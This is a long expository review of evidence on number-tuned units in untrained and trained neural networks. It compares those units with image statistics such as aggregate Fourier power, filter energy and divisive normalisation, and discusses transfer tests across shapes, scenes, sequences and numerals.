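Kim and colleagues take their result to show that number sense needs no learning. Monkeys that have never learned to discriminate number have neurons tuned to it, and newborn animals distinguish quantities. If random connections between layers can produce tuned units, a number detector needs neither specific genetic instructions nor experience. On this view, the ease of producing tuned units supports the explanation, because an ability found in animals as different as bees and monkeys is more likely to have a simple origin than to need elaborate wiring.

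Zhang and Wu found that 12.8% of units in their own untrained network passed the test, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that the test is at fault. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper extended the doubt to biology, wondering how confident researchers can be that the tuning curves they record from real neurons are relevant to number if random networks have such curves too.

Both sides accept that units in random networks pass the rule, but they disagree about what passing means. The rule cannot settle this, because the simple unit above gives the same curve whether s measures number or an image statistic that rises with it. If s is number, or something that follows number under every reasonable control, Kim and colleagues have identified a plausible origin for number tuning. If s is a statistic that the three image sets failed to control, the untrained network shows only that the controls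 were inadequate.

The innate account also has to explain how an animal uses the tuned cells. In the network experiments, a classifier learns from labelled pairs which responses indicate the larger number. A newborn animal has had no such training, so its brain would also need an inborn way to read the cells, which random wiring may not explain even if it explains the cells themselves.

The sceptical account is stronger against networks than against animals. In monkeys, the evidence for number neurons goes beyond tuning curves. The neurons respond less strongly to their preferred number when the animal judges wrongly, and some cells prefer the same number whether the items are dots or sounds. An untrained image network offers no comparable evidence, so the similarity between its tuning curves and a monkey's is a reason to give the monkey's curves less weight but doesn't justify dismissing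 the neurons.

As a further control, an experimenter could test how easily units meet the selection rule for properties that no one expects a brain to encode, such as the number of dots whose horizontal position in pixels is an even number. The images would need to vary this property independently of total number. If a random network had far fewer units selective for these properties than for number, its architecture would favour number or something closely tied to it. If it had about as many, the 8.52% would be weak evidence of a preference for number in particular.

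## Image statistics that follow number even when area and spacing are controlled

Aggregate Fourier power, a measure of an image's contrast, is the best-documented property that rises with the number of dots but hardly depends on their size or spacing.

### Spatial frequency and the Fourier transform

Any greyscale image is the sum of a uniform grey and many gratings, which are patterns of smoothly alternating light and dark stripes. Each grating has an orientation, a spatial frequency (the number of light–dark cycles that fit across the image), an amplitude (the strength of its contrast) and a phase (the position of its stripes). The Fourier transform calculates the amplitude and phase of every grating in an image. Low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies add sharp edges and fine detail.

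Moving a dot shifts the phases of its gratings but leaves their amplitudes unchanged. In an image with several dots, gratings with the same frequency and orientation reinforce each other if their stripes line up, and cancel if the light stripes of one fall on the dark stripes of another.

This description suits early vision because neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to contrast at particular orientations and spatial frequencies. Many filters in the first layer of a network trained on photographs do the same.

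### How to compute aggregate Fourier power

In *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022) set the background of each dot image to 0 and the dots to 1. They took the image's Fourier transform and summed its absolute values in rings one cycle per image wide, each covering all orientations. As frequency increases, these sums rise to a peak and then fall to a clear minimum. The frequencies below that minimum make up the first harmonic. Aggregate Fourier power is the total within the first harmonic, divided by a constant that makes the result about 1 for a single dot.

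Aggregate Fourier power is a sum of amplitudes, although "power" usually means squared amplitude. The squared amplitudes, summed over all frequencies, equal a fixed multiple of the variance in pixel brightness, which depends on the total area of the dots. An equal-area set would therefore hold the sum of squared amplitudes constant, but it doesn't hold aggregate Fourier power constant.

For dots of equal contrast, Paul and colleagues found that aggregate Fourier power grows roughly as

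power ∝ n^0.47,

where n is the number of dots. Doubling the number multiplies the power by about 1.4, and going from 4 dots to 16 multiplies it by about 1.9. The relationship held up to 175 dots, the most they tested.

The growth is close to a square root because of how the gratings combine. At any one frequency and orientation, equal dots contribute gratings of equal amplitude, but with phases that depend on the dots' positions. Adding these gratings is like joining arrows of equal length end to end in random directions. The average distance from one end of the chain to the other is exactly 1 arrow length for one arrow, 1.27 for two, and about 0.89√n for many. Over the whole range, it therefore grows slightly more slowly than √n, which fits an exponent just below 0.5.

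### Why dot size cancels

Enlarging a dot narrows the first harmonic of its spectrum, because larger shapes consist mostly of lower frequencies, and raises the amplitudes within that harmonic. In an image 768 pixels wide, the first harmonic ends at about 59 cycles per image for a dot 16 pixels in diameter and at about 29 for a 32-pixel dot. The larger dot's first harmonic therefore has half as many rings, but each ring contains twice as much amplitude on average, so the total stays the same. Paul and colleagues confirmed this for single circles with diameters from 3 to 240 pixels (smaller ones do not render accurately).

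Spacing has little effect because moving dots apart mainly changes phases. With seven dots, the power rose slightly as they spread out. The relationship no longer holds when the gaps between dots are smaller than the dots, and dots that almost touch have a spectrum like that of one large item.

Size cancels only because the upper limit of the sum depends on dot size. Paul and colleagues argue that this limit is a convenience, because the power in every further harmonic is proportional to the power in the first. However, for a sharp-edged circle, the second harmonic contains 50% as much power as the first, the third 39% and the fourth 33%, and the power in later harmonics shrinks so slowly that the sum is infinite without an upper limit. In any fixed range of frequencies, a large dot has more harmonics than a small one, so its total power is higher. If the range covers many harmonics, the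 total grows roughly with the square root of the dot's diameter.

A network's filters have fixed sizes in pixels, so a unit that added up amplitudes over a wide range of spatial frequencies would follow the square root of total perimeter, and changing the size of the dots would reveal this. To follow aggregate Fourier power as Paul and colleagues define it, the network would also have to discount the extra harmonics of large dots. The same problem arises for the brain. Paul and colleagues consider it unlikely that the visual system finds the limit as their analysis does, and suggest that it might suppress responses to higher harmonics instead.

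### A unit that passes the usual controls

A unit that followed aggregate Fourier power would pass most of the tests described so far. In a regression on number, Size and Spacing, the logarithm of its response would have a coefficient of 0.47 for number, about zero for Size and a small positive value for Spacing. In the images of Nasr and colleagues, eight circles have a power of about 2.7 whether the experimenter fixes dot size, total area or total perimeter. A unit driven only by this statistic would therefore respond to number in much the same way in all these sets, and an analysis of variance could easily miss the small differences.

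The mixed-shape set could reveal such a unit, because triangles have more aggregate Fourier power than circles. But only some of the shapes would help, since Paul and colleagues found that regular polygons with four or more corners have about the same power as circles.

The statistic only rises with number, but it could also produce tuned units. If the signal s in the simple unit that peaks at four items were this statistic, the unit would in fact respond most to a certain amount of contrast.

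### Early and late responses in the brain

Paul and colleagues tested whether activity in the human brain follows number or Fourier power. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity, while participants watched groups of one to seven dots, with periods of twenty dots in between. The main comparison used five participants who saw four types of display. Three types each kept one property constant (total area, dot size or total perimeter), and the fourth crowded the dots together. The participants pressed a button when the dots were white instead of black and did not judge number.

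In V1 and the next visual areas, responses kept rising as number increased, but only in the part of each area that processes the place where the dots appeared. The logarithm of aggregate Fourier power predicted these responses better than the logarithm of number, which did better than total area, total perimeter, density, the convex hull and several other properties. Areas further along, from the side of the occipital lobe to the parietal and frontal lobes, had tuned responses that did not depend on where the dots appeared. Models tuned to number predicted these responses better than models tuned to Fourier power.

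Fourier power explained a median of only 0.54 percentage points more of the variation than number in the early areas, and number explained only 1.04 points more than Fourier power in the later ones. Neither difference was statistically significant for the crowded displays. Small differences are expected because the displays barely separate the two quantities. If power were exactly proportional to n^0.47, its logarithm would be proportional to the logarithm of number, and the two models of early responses would make identical predictions. The comparison therefore depends on slight departures from that formula. Varying the dots' contrast would have separated the quantities much better, but the experiment did not do this systematically. Paul and colleagues support their reading of the early areas with earlier evidence that lowering contrast reduces V1 responses but hardly changes perceived number.

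Nieder places these results in a wider disagreement about where the brain extracts number. On the late-processing view, number emerges in association areas of the parietal and frontal lobes, which combine information across the visual field and the senses. On the early-processing view, the first visual areas already register number, as they do brightness or motion. Supporters of early processing cite electrical signals that follow number within about 75 milliseconds after a display appears, and adaptation, in which looking at many dots makes later groups look less numerous. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* reports that adapting to larger numbers flattens the rise in early visual responses, and that the effect grows from V1 onwards.

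Nieder's objection to the early view is that a neuron in V1 receives input from only a small part of the visual field, so it cannot register the number of dots in the whole display. Imaging and scalp recordings combine the activity of a great many such neurons, and this total can follow number even if no single neuron does. In the parietal and frontal lobes of monkeys, single neurons were tuned to the number of dots even when the dots lay outside the region where small test stimuli could excite them.

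He concludes that early visual areas encode the display's spatial-frequency content and that tuning to number arises later. An experiment he describes, by Bonn and Odic (2024), supports the first claim. After looking at gratings, which contain no countable items, people underestimated the number of dots in a display. Spatial frequency can therefore influence perceived number, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the only input.

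### What the published network curves can show

Paul and colleagues also compared Fourier power with the monotonic units in Kim and colleagues' untrained AlexNet and in a network that Stoianov and Zorzi (2012) had trained to reproduce dot images without number labels. They took eight response curves from a figure in each publication, without showing either network any images. They rescaled the curves to the same range and correlated each one with aggregate Fourier power and with the logarithm of number. The curves matched Fourier power better.

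This result concerns the shape of the curves, which, like many functions, bend more than a straight line but less than a logarithm. A quadratic curve, which has nothing to do with image contrast, fitted them about as well as Fourier power did (p = 0.53). A unit that measured number itself and compressed its output roughly to a square root would fit too. The comparison makes Fourier power a plausible explanation in these networks, but it doesn't show that their units follow it.

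Paul and colleagues did not compare tuned units with Fourier power, because these units prefer different numbers and so have no single response curve to match. Their study therefore does not show whether the tuned units reported by Nasr and colleagues, or by Kim and colleagues, follow number or Fourier power. The comparison is relevant to those units only if they get their input from monotonic ones, as Kim and colleagues propose. Nieder cites the 2024 study of trained networks by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger as evidence that networks without object training respond to simple image statistics of this kind.

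### Filter energy

Dakin, Tibber and colleagues (2011) argued in *A common visual metric for approximate number and density* that people's senses of number and density are intertwined, and that both can be estimated from just two filters, one responding to fine detail and the other to coarse detail.

Each filter has a centre and a surround. At every position in the image, it subtracts the brightness of the surround from the brightness of the centre, so it gives no output in a uniform area and a strong output near edges. A small filter responds to high spatial frequencies and a large one to low frequencies. The energy of a filter is its squared output, added up over the image. The energy of the small filter rises with the number of dots because each dot adds more edge. The energy of the large filter depends more on the area that the group covers. Dividing the first by the second gives a measure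 of density:

density signal = energy of small filter / energy of large filter

*An Adaptable Metric Shapes Perceptual Space* summarises the idea as using high frequencies to stand in for content and low frequencies for area.

The small filter is easier to rule out than aggregate Fourier power because its energy depends strongly on dot size. If the dots are much larger than the filter, it responds only along their edges, so its energy is roughly proportional to total perimeter. A unit that tracked this energy would have the same coefficients as one that tracked perimeter. Paul and colleagues found that neither the small filter nor the ratio predicted early visual responses as well as number did.

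Morgan, Raphael and colleagues (2014), in *A texture-processing model of the ‘visual sense of number’*, tested how well such a simple mechanism could judge number. People and a filter model compared the same pairs of displays, and one display in each pair had 64 dots. The table gives the smallest difference in number that the model could reliably detect, as a percentage of 64. In each cell, the first value is for displays that differed in the area the group of dots covered, and the second is for displays that differed in density.

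| Model | Same blur on all dots | Blur differs between the two displays |
|---|---|---|
| Small filter | Below 1% in both | 38% and 38% |
| Large filter | 15% and 20.5% | 51.5% and 56% |
| Small filter, corrected for blur | Not needed | 7.3% and 7.9% |

Blur removes high frequencies, so a display of many blurred dots can have less fine detail than a display of a few sharp ones. With unequal blur, the small filter performed worse than the best human observers but better than some. People needed an average difference of 27.8% in their hardest condition, which combined unequal blur with differences in density.

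In another experiment, Morgan and colleagues varied the blur of each dot, the size of the display and the contrast of the dots. People needed a difference of about 39% on average. Varying the contrast had no detectable effect on them, but it made the task impossible for the model. When Morgan and colleagues compressed the range of contrasts logarithmically, as they suppose the visual system does, the model could detect a difference of 17%, again better than people could.

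These corrections make it harder to rule out a low-level explanation, because a unit that tolerates changes in blur or contrast may be using filter energy with a suitable correction. But the correction for blur is less simple. The model first isolated single dots and measured how blurred they were, and a mechanism that has to pick out individual items measures more than texture.

### Centre-surround filters with divisive normalisation

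The correction is built into the filters of Park and Huber's model, which responds mostly to number and only slightly to Size and Spacing. Croteau, Fornaciai and colleagues (2024) set out the model's four-step computation in *The divisive normalization model of visual number sense* and tested it on new displays.

1. Centre-surround filters of several sizes scan the image. Croteau and colleagues used five sizes, each twice as wide as the one before.
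2. A rectifier replaces negative outputs with zero. The result for the filter at position i is its driving input, Dᵢ.
3. The model squares each driving input and divides it by a constant plus the weighted sum of the squared inputs around it:

   Rᵢ = Dᵢ² / (c + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Dⱼ²)

The constant c, which Croteau and colleagues set to 1, prevents division by zero. The weight wᵢⱼ decreases with the distance between positions i and j, more slowly for larger filters. The sum runs over filters of all sizes.
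4. The model adds all the normalised responses Rᵢ.

A simplified example shows why the division removes most of the effect of size. Suppose a small dot fully activates 10 neighbouring filters and a large dot fully activates 100, so that D = 1 for each activated filter. Suppose also that each filter's denominator includes the full activity of all the filters activated by the same dot, and none from filters activated by distant dots. Each of the small dot's filters then gives 1 / (1 + 10), and the ten together give 0.91.

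| Display | Sum before division | Sum after division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 small dot | 10 | 0.91 |
| 1 large dot | 100 | 0.99 |
| 4 small dots, far apart | 40 | 3.64 |
| 4 large dots, far apart | 400 | 3.96 |
| 4 small dots, close enough to share one denominator | 40 | 0.98 |

A tenfold difference in the activity that a dot causes shrinks to about 9%, while each additional distant dot adds nearly 1 to the total. In the full model, the weights decline gradually, so the response to a dot keeps rising slowly with its area. Crowding also reduces the total less abruptly.

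The division also removes much of the effect of contrast. Halving the contrast of the large dot reduces each squared input to 0.25, but the sum after division drops only from 0.99 to 0.96. Aggregate Fourier power would fall by half. Lowering the contrast of all the dots therefore tests Fourier power strongly but this model only weakly.

Croteau and colleagues tested the model on an illusion in which a mixed group looks less numerous than a uniform one. People compared 25 rectangles with groups of varying number. On average, 25 rectangles of mixed sizes looked as numerous as 21.1 uniform ones, while 25 of equal size looked as numerous as 22.9. Mixing orientations had a smaller effect, with averages of 21.9 for mixed orientations and 22.6 for uniform ones. The model's summed response was 9.75% lower for mixed sizes than for equal sizes, because the larger rectangles raised the response by less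 than the smaller ones lowered it.

The model showed no drop for mixed orientations because its round filters do not distinguish orientations. Croteau and colleagues added a second stage of oriented filters to produce the drop, and so predicted that the two illusions would arise at different stages of vision. Scalp recordings from 41 other people supported this, as the two kinds of mixture changed brain responses at different times and places. The difference in timing was a prediction, but the drop for mixed orientations was not, because the second stage was added to account for it.

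Displays that mix item sizes are a useful test for network units too, because total area and number can stay the same. A unit whose response fell by about a tenth when sizes were mixed would behave like the normalisation model. But human judgments change in the same direction, so this drop would not show that the unit lacked a humanlike sense of number.

### Images that separate number from contrast

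To tell number apart from aggregate Fourier power, an experimenter needs images in which the usual relation between them does not hold. Paul and colleagues recommend several kinds of such images.

| Change to the image | Aggregate Fourier power | Number as people perceive it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast for all items | Falls in proportion to contrast | Stays the same while the items are clearly visible |
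| Blur | Falls | Falls |
| Stars with four or more points instead of circles | Mostly falls | Can change with complex shapes |
| Random phases for all gratings | Stays the same | No separate items remain |
| Bars between dots, joined rather than broken | Stays the same | Falls |

Varying contrast separates Fourier power from number the most. Sixteen dots at half contrast have about as much power as 3.7 dots at full contrast. If number and contrast vary independently over the same fourfold range, the correlation between the logarithms of power and number drops from nearly 1 to about 0.43. A unit that follows Fourier power will then have a contrast coefficient about twice its number coefficient, while a unit that follows number will have a contrast coefficient of zero. Nasr and colleagues set rules for size, arrangement and shape in their three image sets, but not for contrast. Cho and colleagues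 used eight combinations of dot colour and background, but their classifier's accuracy does not show what any single unit followed.

This test can mislead in networks of rectifiers. If the units' biases are zero and the background enters the network as zero, halving the contrast halves every unit's response to every image, so the tuning curves shrink but their peaks don't move. An experimenter who looked only at preferred numbers would conclude that the units ignored contrast, even if all their inputs depended on it. Giving each dot its own contrast avoids the problem because the new image isn't a scaled copy of the old one. Paul and colleagues found that such mixtures make power much less predictable from number. When they widened the range of contrasts within a display from 0.1 to 0.85, the spread in power between displays grew by about 300%, while the mean rose by only about 10%.

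Phase scrambling keeps the amplitude of every grating in a dot image but shifts each grating's stripes to a random position, which turns the dots into a cloudy texture with no separate items. A unit that follows Fourier power should respond to the scrambled version of an eight-dot image as it does to the original. V1 responds strongly to scrambled images, but even V2, the next visual area, responds poorly. A unit that stops responding when the image is scrambled does not necessarily encode number, because it may simply need sharp edges.

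The reverse approach is to leave the phases unchanged and equalise the amplitudes across all images, so that the spectrum no longer varies with number. *The ratio effect in visual numerosity comparisons is preserved* (Adriano, Girelli and Rinaldi, 2021) found that people's comparisons of dot displays still depended on the ratio between the numbers after this change. People performed better with the original images, though, so the spectrum may contribute to perceived number, or equalising it may just make the dots harder to see. A related study, *Spatial frequency equalization does not prevent spatial–numerical associations*, found that people still tend to associate numbers with positions in space after equalisation.

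Equalising amplitude across images lowers contrast more in images with more dots, because they start with higher amplitudes. Sixteen dots end up with roughly half the contrast of four. A unit whose response still changes with number in equalised images could therefore be responding to the contrast of single dots. Experimenters can check for this by also testing images in which contrast and number vary independently.

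The choice of which measure to equalise also matters. *Archerfish number discrimination* describes dot displays with the usual controls for dot size, area, perimeter, spacing and convex hull. It found that total spatial-frequency power was higher for the smaller number when dot radius was equal, and higher for the larger number when total perimeter was equal. Aggregate Fourier power would be higher for the larger number in both cases, so the two power measures differ. A claim to have controlled for spatial frequency is therefore hard to interpret without the formula for the measure used.

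### Joined dots

In the connectedness illusion, people see fewer items when thin bars join pairs of dots than when the same bars lie free between the dots. Fourier power might explain this, because Paul and colleagues found that two joined dots have less power than two dots and a separate bar.

They then cut each bar in the middle and rotated the halves around the centres of their dots, so that each dot still had half a bar attached but the halves no longer met. The broken version had the same power as the joined pair, yet people see it as more numerous. Another result against the Fourier explanation is that people see a joined pair as less numerous than two dots without any bar, even though the joined pair has more power.

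Paul and colleagues repeated the test with illusory connections. They cut notches in the background colour into the dots, so that observers see a faint bar joining two dots when the notches line up. The notches lowered the pair's Fourier power by the same amount whether or not they lined up, but perceived number falls only when they do, so Fourier power can't account for the drop in perceived number. Paul and colleagues attribute the drop to later processes that divide the image into objects. They cite scalp recordings in which early brain responses follow the number of dots regardless of connections, and connections affect only later responses. The Pisa Vision Lab (2017) reports that joining items lowers perceived number in sparse patterns but not in dense ones.

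The same images could test whether a network unit responds to number or to aggregate Fourier power. Eight dots joined in four pairs and eight dots with broken, rotated bars have the same total area, number of dots and aggregate Fourier power. A unit that followed Fourier power would respond equally to both. If a unit that prefers four responded more to the joined version, and a unit that prefers eight responded less, connecting the dots would be shifting their responses toward a lower number, as it does human judgments.

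The one remaining difference between the images is that broken bars have free ends and joined bars do not, so a unit that responds to line endings could also tell them apart. To control for this, the experimenter could bend each half-bar into a loop that returns to its own dot, which removes the free ends without joining the two dots. If the unit responded to the looped dots as it did to the dots with broken bars, the free ends would not explain the difference in its responses.

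## Whether the response carries over to new objects and new formats

An experimenter can control for known magnitudes by varying the area, spacing and contrast of white dots on black, but this leaves untested any regularity that all such images share. A transfer test changes the kind of image. For example, the experimenter selects units or trains a classifier on solid circles, then tests them on triangles without adjusting anything.

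A simple formula shows why the difference matters. For n equal circles,

(total perimeter)² / total area = 4πn,

whatever their size or position. A unit that computed this ratio would follow number exactly in any set of equal circles, however well the experimenter had separated number from area and perimeter. For squares, however, the ratio is 16n, and for equilateral triangles it is about 20.8n. The unit would therefore respond to four squares as it does to 5.1 circles, and to four triangles as it does to 6.6. Changing the shape exposes the shortcut even if nobody has thought of the formula.

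Some changes of shape are weaker tests than they look. Squares, for example, have about the same aggregate Fourier power as circles, so the response of a unit that tracked this statistic would carry over from one to the other.

### From new sizes to written numerals

The table lists transfer tests in rough order of difficulty. The last column gives a simpler property that could produce successful transfer by itself.

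| Change | What it disturbs | What might carry over instead of number |
|---|---|---|
| New sizes | The usual area and edge length of an item | Aggregate Fourier power |
| New shapes and colours | Corners, edge length for a given area, whether items are lighter or darker than the background | Total contrast |
| Outlines instead of solid items | Filled area, and the number of edges per item | Size of the region the items occupy |
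| Natural scenes | Uniform items on a plain background | Clutter |
| Sequences | The presence of all the items at once | Total duration |
| Other senses | The image itself | Total duration or intensity |
| Written numerals | Any link between the quantity meant and the number of things shown | The number word or digit that both formats call for |

*A generalized sense of number* holds that a truly abstract number sense should cover any set of discrete elements, whether they appear together or in sequence, and whichever of the senses perceives them. Most experiments on networks test only the cases in the first four rows of the table.

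### Changing only the size

Zhang and Wu used the same network architecture as Nasr and colleagues, but trained the network to classify dot images by number. The training set had 9,600 images, 200 for each combination of the sixteen numbers and three stimulus sets. On new images made by the same rules, the network was right 95.6% of the time. When Zhang and Wu increased the variation in object size by half, accuracy fell to 64.2%, compared with about 6% for guessing.

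The network was accurate for one, two and four items, but its answers became increasingly uncertain from six upwards. Zhang and Wu compare this with subitizing, people's ability to recognise up to about four items at a glance. The choice of numbers may also have contributed. Three was not a possible answer, so the network never had to distinguish it from four. Two and four are each double the next smaller answer, while thirty is only 7% more than twenty-eight.

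On familiar kinds of images, 68.4% of the units in the last convolutional layer passed the selection test, and about 60% still passed with 100 images per cell. On images with greater size variation, the share fell to zero at 100 images per cell. Sample size cannot explain this difference, because it was the same in both cases.

Units can therefore pass the selection test in a network that does not generalise well. The network was trained to give the same answer for a number in all three stimulus sets, and the test checked whether its units responded alike to those same sets. A unit that passed had learned to respond alike despite the differences between the sets, but its response might still change over a wider range of sizes.

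### Shape, colour and outline

Wu, Zhang and Shu (2019), in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, had already tried a wider range of changes on a smaller network. They trained it to classify images by the number of white circles on a black background, from one to six. The circles varied in size, and their total area was statistically independent of their number. The network classified new images of the same kind almost perfectly.

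The table summarises how it responded to other kinds, using averages calculated from the published response tables. Guessing would give an accuracy of 17%.

| Test images | Accuracy | Average answer for 1 item | For 3 items | For 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles with 50% more size variation | 86% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| White squares | 76% | 1.1 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| White triangles | 45% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
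| Black circles on white | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| White rings | 22% | 2.3 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

With the wider range of sizes, the network was still right 96% of the time for four circles but only 67% for five. The network could answer three or five as well as four, so the wide gaps between numbers in Zhang and Wu's study are not the only reason that accuracy stayed high for small numbers.

The errors suggest that the network used edges. It overestimated triangles more than squares, as a unit that computed the ratio of squared perimeter to area would. But that unit would give an answer of five for three triangles, and the network's average answer was only 3.6. The ratio also gives an approximate count when circles differ in size, and a response to corners could also explain why the network overestimated triangles more than squares. Rings have an inner and an outer edge, which may explain why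 the network overestimated them most.

Swapping black and white moved the network's answers towards the middle of the range. But for every kind of image, the average answer still rose with the number of items, so the network still had some information related to number, which accuracy alone would not show.

Wu and colleagues then tried to prevent the network from relying on edges. They trained it on outlines of varied shapes, scaled so that total outline length had nearly the same distribution for every number of objects. Accuracy on new images of this kind was about 94%, but it dropped to 46% when they enlarged the objects by half and to 36% when they shrank them by half. The network underestimated the number of enlarged objects and overestimated the number of shrunken ones, and it classified three shrunken objects as four 90% of the time.

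Their explanation rests on an identity like those behind the DeWind axes:

total outline = number × average outline per object

If the total outline length is the same at every number, the outline length per object must fall as number rises. The network could then learn to associate short outlines with large numbers, so enlarging the objects would make it respond as if there were fewer of them. Equalising the outline length per object instead would make the total rise with number.

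Total outline equals number times outline per object, so the two measures cannot both be independent of number. Wu and colleagues conclude that no preparation of the training images can force a network to discover number, but the identity supports only a weaker claim, because both measures can still be poor guides to number. If their product varies independently of number, over a range five times as wide on a logarithmic scale, each measure's correlation with number is only about 0.2 in absolute value. A network that relied on either one would make many errors in training, so training would favor a better cue.

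They also designed a convolutional network by hand that can count without these shortcuts. It has only 54 weights, arranged in six small filters that it applies repeatedly. The filters strip pixels from the edge of each object without breaking it apart, until each object is a single pixel. The number of remaining pixels then equals the number of objects, whatever their size or shape, as long as they have no holes. This network would therefore fail on rings too.

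Ordinary training did not find these weights, even when it started close to them. Training succeeded only after Wu and colleagues divided the task into stripping away edges, finding connected objects and counting them. The combined network generalised to new sizes and shapes, but the researchers had supplied much of the solution.

### Few or many

Animals and children can learn to sort quantities into "few" and "many" without naming them. In the bisection task, an experimenter trains them on small and large numbers and then tests them on the numbers in between. In *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023) gave this task to four kinds of network. They trained each on images of one or two circles ("few") and six or seven ("many"), then tested it on images of one to seven.

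The displays came in six types. The circles varied in size, had one fixed size, had a constant total area or had a constant total circumference, and the last two types were also shown in outline. ResNet, a convolutional network, and Swin, which merges neighbouring patches of the image in stages, made few errors when training and test displays were of the same type. Their answers usually moved gradually from "few" to "many" as the number of circles increased, as animals' answers do.

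Transfer between types often failed. Some networks gave the same answer to every number, while others reversed their answers, classifying small numbers as "many" and large numbers as "few". The reversal appeared in all four kinds of network after training on displays with constant total circumference.

Kajić and Nematzadeh suspect that these networks had learned to use white area. When total circumference is constant, seven circles have only a seventh of the area of one, so a larger white area means fewer circles. Relying on this rule could produce both kinds of failure. When the circles have a fixed size, seven have seven times the area of one, so the rule gives the wrong answer. When total area is constant, it would give the same answer for every number.

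Training on five display types and testing on the sixth worked better than training on one, especially for ResNet and Swin, but the networks still failed on outlines with constant total circumference. Mixing display types makes the easy shortcuts available in a single type less reliable. The training sets were small, with 400 images for one type and 2,000 for five, and the networks started from random weights. More data or earlier training on photographs might have improved transfer.

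### Learning from put, take and shake

A network trained without number labels generalised much further beyond its training range. *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain* (Kondapaneni and Perona, 2021) modelled a child playing with small objects in a bowl. The network compared images from before and after an action and had to recognise whether the child had put an object in, taken one out or shaken the bowl. The training images contained at most three objects.

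The same layers reduced each of the two images to a short list of numbers, and a classifier identified the action from both lists. Shaking moves the objects without changing how many there are, so the network had to ignore position. It also had to detect a difference of one object, because putting and taking change the number by one.

Kondapaneni and Perona then showed the network single images with up to thirty objects. The outputs lay along a line, almost perfectly ordered by number. A clustering program given no labels found a separate group for each number from zero up to somewhere between five and eight. For larger numbers, position along the line gave an estimate within about 10–15% of the true number, usually a little too low.

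The transfer here is to new numbers rather than new kinds of objects, since all the objects were squares. In the harder version, the squares varied in contrast and size, with sides from 10 to 30 pixels. If the side lengths were chosen independently and spread evenly over this range, the standard deviation of the total area would be about 54% of the mean for one square but only about 10% for thirty. Total area would therefore be a poor guide to number in the training images but a good one at thirty.

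Kondapaneni and Perona checked this possibility with pairs of similar numbers, such as 16 and 18. If the network relied on total area, it should make more errors when the image with fewer squares had the larger total area. They found no large bias of this kind for total area, overall brightness or the region the squares covered. That makes these three explanations unlikely, but perimeter and spatial frequency would need the same check.

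The classifier could not recognize actions involving many more than three objects, although the outputs stayed in order up to thirty. It had learned to compare outputs only within a small part of the line they formed, so it could fail elsewhere even though the outputs still contained the information it needed.

### Rendered scenes and everyday objects

Dot images lack much of what makes number hard to perceive in ordinary scenes, where objects differ from one another and the background contains edges. *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* tested networks on photorealistic computer-generated images. Convolutional networks trained to recognise objects encoded number even when the objects and scene changed, while untrained networks did not and appeared to encode simple scene statistics instead.

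This result shows a clearer difference between trained and untrained networks than dot displays do. Cho and colleagues could compare numbers of white dots on a black background almost as accurately using an untrained AlexNet as using a trained one. If untrained networks succeed on dots and fail on realistic scenes, their success on dots probably depends on something particular to dot displays.

However, the information in the trained networks was spread across many units. According to Brandes and colleagues, the same study found that units selected with dot displays performed no better than chance when used to identify number in realistic images. This is among the most direct evidence against the claim that such units are number detectors, because a detector for four should respond to four cups as well as to four dots.

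Brandes and colleagues trained their own networks on number using rendered everyday objects, and what the networks learned transferred partly to new objects. The networks were tested on two changed test sets, one with a different rule for object size and one with unfamiliar objects. On average across the two sets, the number network's classification score fell from 0.64 to about 0.54, and the combined network's fell from 0.69 to about 0.54. Unfamiliar objects caused the larger drop, mainly for numbers from 6 to 20.

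Almost no units in these networks passed the selection test. Most units passed in Zhang and Wu's network, yet its accuracy still fell by a third when sizes changed. The two studies used different images, so the drops in accuracy are not directly comparable, but the share of units that pass is a poor predictor of whether a network will generalise.

Brandes and colleagues found little information about number in their object-trained network, which seems to contradict the study with realistic scenes. They suggest that task difficulty may explain the difference, since their classifier had to distinguish sixteen closely spaced numbers, while the other study used six widely spaced ones.

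*Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks and humans* also found a code spread across a group of units, in this case the AlexNet layer that assigns categories. As the number of objects in a scene rose, the layer's overall activation increased and the variation between its units decreased. But scenes with more objects can also have more clutter and more kinds of object, and either might raise the activation of category units. Testing scenes with equal clutter but different numbers of objects would help separate these explanations.

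People can count objects they do not recognise. *Zero shot counting with a dual stream neural network model* (2024) contrasts people with networks trained on labelled numbers, which often fail to count objects that were not in their training images. The paper proposes a network with two processing streams as a model of how people count unfamiliar objects.

### Sequences, sounds and numerals

A standard image-recognition network keeps no memory of previous images, so it cannot respond to the number of flashes in a sequence, but a network with memory can. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) study networks that learned to count items in sequences and examine how closely the networks' activity resembles the variables of a counting program. Their experiments do not test whether one variable can represent the number of items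 in both a sequence and a picture.

Some of a monkey's number cells respond to number in only one format. *A generalized sense of number* describes one group of cells in the parietal lobe that is selective for number in sequences, another for number in simultaneous displays, and a third for both. A network unit that responded to number only in simultaneous displays would not encode it fully abstractly, but the same is true of some neurons that researchers call number neurons.

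Written numerals instead test whether a network has learned the convention that links a symbol to a quantity. An image of the digit 8 contains one object, so a unit that encodes the number of visible items should respond to it as it does to one dot. If a network trained only to recognise objects fails to link the digit to eight objects, that is not evidence that it lacks a visual code for number.

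*Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment* examines how a network could learn to link numerals with quantities. The network first learned to compare dot arrays, then to match arrays with numerals, and finally to compare numerals. Its ability to compare quantities carried over from dots to numerals only when the two formats produced similar activity patterns. Training it to compare a numeral with an array aligned the patterns more strongly than training it to give both the same label. Further practice with numerals made the patterns diverge again and reduced performance on dots, although the patterns within each format stayed in numerical order.

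Two formats can align across a whole layer even if no single unit prefers the same number in both. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tests for this agreement in single units of large language models, but it compares digits with number words, not numerals with sets of objects. It selects units with peaked responses to digits such as "17" and correlates their tuning curves for digits with those for words such as "seventeen". The average correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral model families and from 0.01 to 0.64 in the Qwen family.

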